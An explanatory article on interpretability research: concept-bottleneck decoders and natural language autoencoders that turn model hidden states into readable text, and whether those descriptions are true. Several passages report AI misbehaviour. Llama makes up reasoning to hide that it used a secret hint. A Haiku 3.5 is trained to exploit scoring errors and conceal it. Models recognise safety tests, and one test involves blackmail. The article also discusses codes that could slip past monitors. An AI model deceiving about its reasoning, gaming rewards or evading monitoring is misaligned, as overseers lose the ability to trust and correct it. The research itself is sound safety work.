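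Each token has its own short list of sixteen concepts, but a 30-token message can have up to 480 active entries, so anyone checking an answer still has to decide which ones matter.

### Dead concepts

During training, a concept can drop out of the top 16 for every token. It then has no effect on the decoder's predictions and gets no training signal that could bring it back. Such concepts are called dead. In a run with 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts died.

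Huang and colleagues revived them with an additional loss. For each hidden state, they look at the concepts that have not been active in the last million tokens and select the 500 that come closest to activating. Let I be this set and w_i the direction that the encoder uses to score concept i. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = -\frac{\epsilon}{500}\sum_{i \in I} w_i \cdot a$$

with ε = 0.0001. Lowering it moves each selected direction slightly towards the hidden state, so the concept is more likely to activate in similar contexts. This kept more than 90% of the concepts alive. Two other remedies, scaling all directions to the same length and starting with more active concepts, did not work.

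Dead concepts waste space in the dictionary and tended to be harder to interpret. Without the additional loss, the average interpretability of the concepts stopped improving, and single concepts became less useful for detecting facts about users.

### Scoring a description

With 32,768 concepts, the descriptions and their evaluation have to be automatic. Huang and colleagues collect the passages in which a concept is most active and have a language model describe what they have in common. Another model, given only the description, predicts where the concept will be active in new passages. The auto-interp score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

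For example, suppose the description is "legal terms" and the new passage is "The court fined him". The model predicts activity on "court" and "fined":

| | The | court | fined | him | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Actual, concept A | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Actual, concept B | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0.14 |

The description fits concept A well. Concept B also responds to "court", but its activity on "him" shows that the description is missing something.

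Huang and colleagues averaged the scores of 400 randomly chosen concepts. The average rose with the amount of training data but began to level off at around 100 million tokens. They compared their encoder with sparse autoencoders trained on the same text to reconstruct Llama's hidden states. With fewer than 36 million training tokens, their encoder scored higher than autoencoders with either 16 or 50 active features. With more data, the autoencoders with 50 active features overtook it. Allowing their encoder more active concepts brought little or no improvement.

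The training goal seems to cause the plateau. Sparse autoencoders trained to preserve Llama's predictions, instead of its hidden states, levelled off in the same way. Huang and colleagues suggest that this goal may be too easy and so stop providing a useful training signal. Reconstructing all 4,096 numbers in a hidden state is harder and forces the dictionary to cover details that have little effect on the next few words.

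### Useful to the decoder, unreadable to people

Huang and colleagues mainly tested whether the decoder could identify what Llama assumed about a user's gender or age, the two attributes they had left out of the question training. They compared it with LatentQA, an earlier design whose decoder receives the complete hidden states. The bottleneck reduced accuracy when there was little pretraining, but the two decoders did about equally well from 36 million tokens onwards. When they used a fixed sparse autoencoder as the encoder, its features had better descriptions but accuracy was poor, so the encoder and decoder evidently have to learn together.

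In one example, a system message tells Llama indirectly that the user is male, and the user then asks about the warning signs of hormonal imbalances. The encoder receives only the hidden states for the user's question. Huang and colleagues list two of the relevant active concepts, both described as responding to men's names. One responds to "Jeff" in the names of people or places, according to its description, and the other to "Luis" in various contexts.

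Neither name occurs in the conversation. The concepts probably respond most strongly to the names and weakly to signs that someone is male. The descriptions come from the strongest activations, which would explain why they mention only the names. The decoder can learn that these concepts often occur with male users. A person who reads "Luis" would more likely conclude that the text mentions somebody called Luis, or that the encoder has made a mistake.

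The description "the name 'Luis'" might get a high auto-interp score because it predicts the concept's activity in web text very well, yet still not tell a reader what the concept contributes to an answer about gender. "Jeff" and "Luis" are also easier to recognize as relevant if the reader already knows that the user is a man. In a similar example with a female user, the descriptions were much clearer, with one mentioning the word "gender" and another mentioning female nouns and pronouns.

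Huang and colleagues describe the encoder as an assistant that learns to produce concepts the decoder can understand. If the decoder were a person, they argue, the concepts would be readable to people by design. But the decoder is a language model, which they call a very rough stand-in for a human. Training does not penalize a concept that only another language model can use.

### What the model does not say about itself

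Language models often produce plausible but false answers when asked to explain their behaviour. Huang and colleagues tested in several situations whether their decoder could explain the models' behaviour more accurately.

In one experiment, Llama was given difficult questions about prime numbers and a secret hint containing the answer. When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama usually made up a clever calculation. The decoder revealed the hint much more often than Llama did. However, the decoder did best without the bottleneck, when it was given the complete hidden states, and LatentQA did almost as well. With 16 concepts, the decoder needed 72 million tokens of pretraining to reach a meaningful success rate.

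Another test used disguised requests that had tricked Llama into giving harmful instructions. On average, the decoder recognized the disguised requests more often than LatentQA or Llama itself. For one type of disguise, it succeeded in 50% of cases with 16 concepts, while every other method stayed below 30%. For a more complicated type, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate, so some of the necessary information was evidently in the hidden states but missing from the list of concepts.

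Without the bottleneck, the decoder can answer some difficult questions better, but nobody can trace its answers back to a few concepts. Training with the bottleneck still seems to help, because the decoder often did better than LatentQA even with the bottleneck removed, when the two designs were otherwise the same.

Huang and colleagues also added the direction for a concept, such as oceans or denim, to Llama's hidden states. The decoder named the concept much more often than Llama or LatentQA did. But when they looked up the dictionary entries nearest the added direction, the sparse autoencoder's descriptions were more relevant. They therefore think an ordinary sparse autoencoder may still be the best dictionary for a person studying the model.

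The list of concepts is most useful for checking a surprising answer. Llama refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. When the researchers asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, about half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts included "legal or formal contexts". Huang and colleagues consider this independent support for the decoder's answers, because the descriptions did not come from the decoder.

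The decoder's answer provides less support than it seems to, because it is based on the same active concepts. The full description of the concept also includes full stops and references to future events, and a concept that broad might be active for harmless requests too. The decoder is also a language model, so it could have produced the answer from background knowledge alone, since companies are known to worry about liability.

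The evidence is better for one arithmetic mistake, Llama's frequent claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When the researchers asked the decoder what Llama was thinking about besides numbers, it mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. As a date, 9/11 does come after 9/9. Earlier work cited by Huang and colleagues found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the error. That experiment tested the neurons' effect on Llama's own answer, which comparing the decoder's answers with its concepts cannot do. A similar experiment could suppress the legal concept inside Llama and record whether Llama still refuses.

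## Written text as the bottleneck: natural language autoencoders

Somebody has to name every entry in a list of concepts, and even an accurate name can puzzle the reader, as "Luis" did in the example about gender. An alternative is to make the bottleneck a short text in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained one language model to describe a hidden state in words and a second to rebuild the hidden state from those words alone (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes English as replacing the learned dictionary of a sparse autoencoder.

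Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a hidden state h from one of that model's middle or later layers, in place of a word in the verbalizer's prompt, and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads z and produces a list of numbers R(z), which should be as close as possible to h. The verbalizer is the encoder, the reconstructor is the prediction head, and the hidden state is both the input and the target. As with Predictive Concept Decoders, the model under study stays unchanged, and its own predictions don't pass through the bottleneck.

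Training minimizes the average squared distance between the original hidden state and the rebuilt one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average hidden state:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

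The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for guessing the average. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale all hidden states to length 1, so the error depends only on direction. If the rebuilt vector also has length 1, the squared distance is 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two vectors. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes the loss in this cosine form. For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions have a cosine of 0.9 with the originals, the loss is 0.2 and the fraction of variance explained is 0.6.

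The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same hidden state, and training makes those with the smallest rebuilding error more likely. A penalty discourages large changes in how the verbalizer writes.

### What the loss does not ask for

The loss does not reward a description for being true or readable. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "a text about baking" for texts about dogs, and vice versa. The reconstructor could learn the swap, and the error would be the same as with accurate descriptions. The identifiability problem therefore applies to sentences as well as numbers. The text also has enough capacity for a private code, since 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to about 8,300 bits.

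The descriptions are readable mainly because of how training starts. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given a hidden state in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features that a language model would need to predict what comes next. They told it to focus on what the model "must be 'thinking about'" and to end with a description of the last words. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the hidden state at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor to produce the hidden state from the summary.

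After this warm start, the reconstructions typically explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the autoencoders in the paper. Progress was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of training steps. In some early runs without the warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the fraction of variance explained kept rising.

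The summaries also reflect the assumptions of Opus 4.5, which wrote them. It was given only the text, not the hidden state, so its summaries are guesses about what another model might compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

A verbalizer could also achieve a low loss by copying the original text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions quote sentences from it, but many training texts are too long for a description to copy in full.

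### Questions with known answers

Nobody knows everything that a hidden state encodes, but researchers can choose cases in which it should contain a particular fact, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implies it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five such tests on autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On every test, the descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder improved from 83% to 86% on a classification test.

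These tests can compare stages of training but don't show that the method is needed, because a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five. They also show that the fraction of variance explained is a poor way to compare autoencoders for different models. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 explained the lowest fraction of variance throughout but did best on four of the five tests.

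Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for facts that a model cannot report well when it reads the text. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small openly available model, for the age group of a blog's writer, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. They tried 32 wordings of each question, and with almost all of them Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from descriptions of four to eight of its own hidden states than from the text itself.

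This is better evidence that the descriptions are useful, but some of the knowledge may come from the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a verbalizer, as a language model, could infer things the hidden state doesn't encode. A more capable model may also not need the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when it read the text alone.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions of hidden states can reveal why a model made a mistake. They gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether its answer changed. A separate language model then read a description of the hidden state at the mark and judged whether the mark had influenced the answer. The score stopped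 improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped. They suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

Longer training made some descriptions less useful. Scores for identifying a book's period and for mentioning a plausible method in mathematics problems rose early, then fell while reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that details useful for rebuilding the hidden state gradually displace those that would help an auditor.

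### Looking for hidden codes

A description might carry information through its exact wording or the order of its points, much as a concept score can leak information through its decimals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by altering descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. If the reconstructor relies on a code in the wording, paraphrasing the description should make the reconstruction much worse.

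Paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French, and shuffling their points each lowered the fraction of variance explained only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Summarizing a description in two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, lowered it more. Both changes also remove ordinary content, so the researchers don't count this as evidence of a code.

The tests make it unlikely that the autoencoders rely on a code in the wording, but they can't detect a code in the meaning. A verbalizer that described texts about dogs as "a text about baking", and vice versa, would pass, because the description would still mention baking after being paraphrased or translated into French. Ruling out such a code requires checking whether the descriptions are true.

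Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the descriptions with the active features of sparse autoencoders fitted to the same model, and found that the features generally supported the descriptions. The agreement is hard to measure precisely because the descriptions tend to be more specific than the features. For instance, a feature for Korean history would fit a description that mentions the wrong Korean king.

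### Changing the text to change the output

Editing a description can test whether its content is connected to what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The description at the line break, before the model had started the second line, already mentioned a rabbit.

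The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They rebuilt a hidden state from the original description z and from the edited one z′, and added the difference to the model's own hidden state at the line break:

$$\Delta = R(z') - R(z), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha \lVert h\rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

α sets the strength of the push. At α = 0.5 and above, the "rabbit" endings disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat".

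The result shows that the reconstructor can turn words into a change that affects the model. It's weaker evidence that the original description was correct, because any text that mentions a mouse might push the model towards "mouse". A stricter test replaces the hidden state entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained on the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning.

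A second experiment avoided naming the desired answer. A formula in the instructions to Opus 4.6 rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description at the end of the formula so that even numbers brought a penalty instead. Adding the resulting difference produced odd answers more often than adding a random direction did, and every answer was still a number. This result is harder to explain as promoting a word from the edited text. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of Opus 4.6.

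### False statements

Many statements in the descriptions are plainly wrong. The description for the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the input. To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary texts and had Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into claims and check each against the text.

| Kind of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
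|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named person or thing | The text mentions a historical figure called Jungjong | 28% |
| Specific detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were related to the subject. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records might name a real chronicle that the text did not mention. The general theme of a description is therefore informative, but most of its names and details are probably wrong. The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

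Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the hidden states at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim about the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. But neighbouring hidden states come from almost the same text, so their descriptions can repeat the same mistake and are not independent evidence.

The reconstructor provides another, weaker signal of whether a claim is true. On average, deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to use for deciding which claims to trust in an individual text.

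Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by adding a reward for claims that a language model could confirm from the text and a penalty for those it could refute. Doing this for the last 50 steps of training made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, although the descriptions became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had inserted into the hidden states. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

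All of these checks concern claims about the input text. A claim such as "the model suspects a test" can't be checked against that text, and the error rate for such claims is unknown. Rewarding accuracy about the text may also make such claims more accurate, or it may only make the descriptions more convincing.

### Starting from false descriptions

If the loss does not reward truth, the truthful part of a description might come from the warm start. A small replication with Qwen2.5-7B tested this by changing the summaries that Claude writes for the warm start. The replication used Anthropic's published code but trained on 20,000 documents instead of 100,000 and limited descriptions to 150 tokens.

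They first added the same sentence to every summary: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to repeat it during the warm start, but the sentence disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A sentence that appears in every description carries no information about the hidden state and takes up space. Next, they had Claude work a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. At the end, 2 out of 1,000 descriptions mentioned Carthage, and neither expressed affection for it. Reinforcement learning can therefore remove a bias that does not help with reconstruction.

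In the main experiment, Claude had to identify the important features of each text and then write something related but false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft originated in Portuguese fishing villages. Some of Claude's statements were still true, and it almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly.

The experimenters tested the finished autoencoders on 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split each description into claims and scored each claim from 0 (false) to 1 (true), with partial credit. The experimenters call a claim plausible if it is true of the text, because nobody can check whether it is true of the model's internal computation.

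| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction between the two autoencoders, but not the gap in plausibility. After training, they explain 0.70 and 0.68 of the variance, but one makes plausible claims about eleven times as often as the other, a difference that can't be inferred from the reconstruction scores. Training also made the normal autoencoder less truthful, with its share of plausible claims falling from 21% to 7.6%.

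The experimenters propose two explanations. The first is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a few true words. A typical description here has three paragraphs, and the last one deals with the final token. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes the same structure in the public autoencoders for the larger models Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Earlier work had found that deleting the last paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two hardly affects it. In a side experiment, the experimenters kept only the last paragraph of Claude's summaries for the warm start. The resulting autoencoder explained 0.67 of the variance after 540 steps, compared with 0.70 for the normal one after a full run of about 780.

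If this explanation is right, the reconstruction score mostly measures how well a description identifies the latest word and what may follow it. Broader statements about the subject or the user, which are usually what an auditor wants, would barely affect the score, so training would do little to correct them.

The second explanation is that the false claims form a code. Claude wrote them in response to a particular text, and a text about exercise may tend to produce different false claims from one about music. A reconstructor can learn these associations, just as it could learn that "baking" means dogs. The two explanations are compatible, and the side experiment supports only the first. Paraphrasing the false claims would not distinguish this kind of code from ordinary content, but it might help to keep the last words and replace the false claims with ones from other texts.

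The replication has clear limits. Qwen2.5-7B is small and fairly old, and even its normal autoencoder was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, which explains only 0.61 of the variance. A larger model or more data might make a false start harder to sustain. Plausibility also dropped during normal training, whereas the share of false claims hardly changed in Anthropic's result. But one example is enough to show that two autoencoders can reconstruct about equally well while differing greatly in how often their descriptions are true. The fraction of variance explained therefore can't establish that a description is true.

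### Use in audits and monitoring

False statements do less harm when a description only suggests what to investigate. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one Russian case, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected, and later found, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. This is good evidence that the descriptions are useful, because the training data could have proved the suspicion wrong.

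The team also used a misaligned version of Haiku 3.5, trained to exploit supposed errors in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to discover this motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents that could read descriptions but not the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools.

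Other uses depend on statements that are harder to verify. Anthropic wants to know whether a model recognizes a safety test without writing this in its output, since it might behave differently in real use. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the descriptions indicated that the model recognized an evaluation. They flagged responses on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

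To check these results, the researchers changed how much a situation should seem like a test. Strengthening the model's internal signal for being tested raised the share of flagged responses, and weakening the signal lowered it. Rewriting test questions to sound more like real requests either lowered the share or left it unchanged. The measure therefore moves in the expected direction, but a rate of 26% doesn't mean that the model recognized exactly 26% of the tests. In one test, where the model could blackmail an engineer, the descriptions indicated awareness less often than the model's own written reasoning did. The 50 sampled tokens often missed the short passage in which the model expressed suspicion, and even descriptions of tokens next to that passage didn't mention the suspicion.

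The compute required limits how much text anyone can monitor this way. Each hidden state requires about 500 tokens of description, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average of several neighbouring hidden states instead. This worked well for detecting that Qwen3-8B had invented a fact, because the signs were spread over the whole invented passage. It worked badly for finding a secret word the model had learned to conceal, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the answer.

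A monitor also has to keep working as the model changes. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the fraction of variance explained falls only slightly when an autoencoder is applied to lightly retrained versions of its original model. That score is weak evidence that the autoencoder's text is true, so someone would also have to repeat the tests with known answers after each update.

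The need for such monitors is growing because models can do more reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models. The update, published on 3 December, moves Anthropic's interpretability team away from its long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks and towards safety work that could help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that turn hidden states into text, but the team does not yet trust these tools enough to make them its main safeguard.
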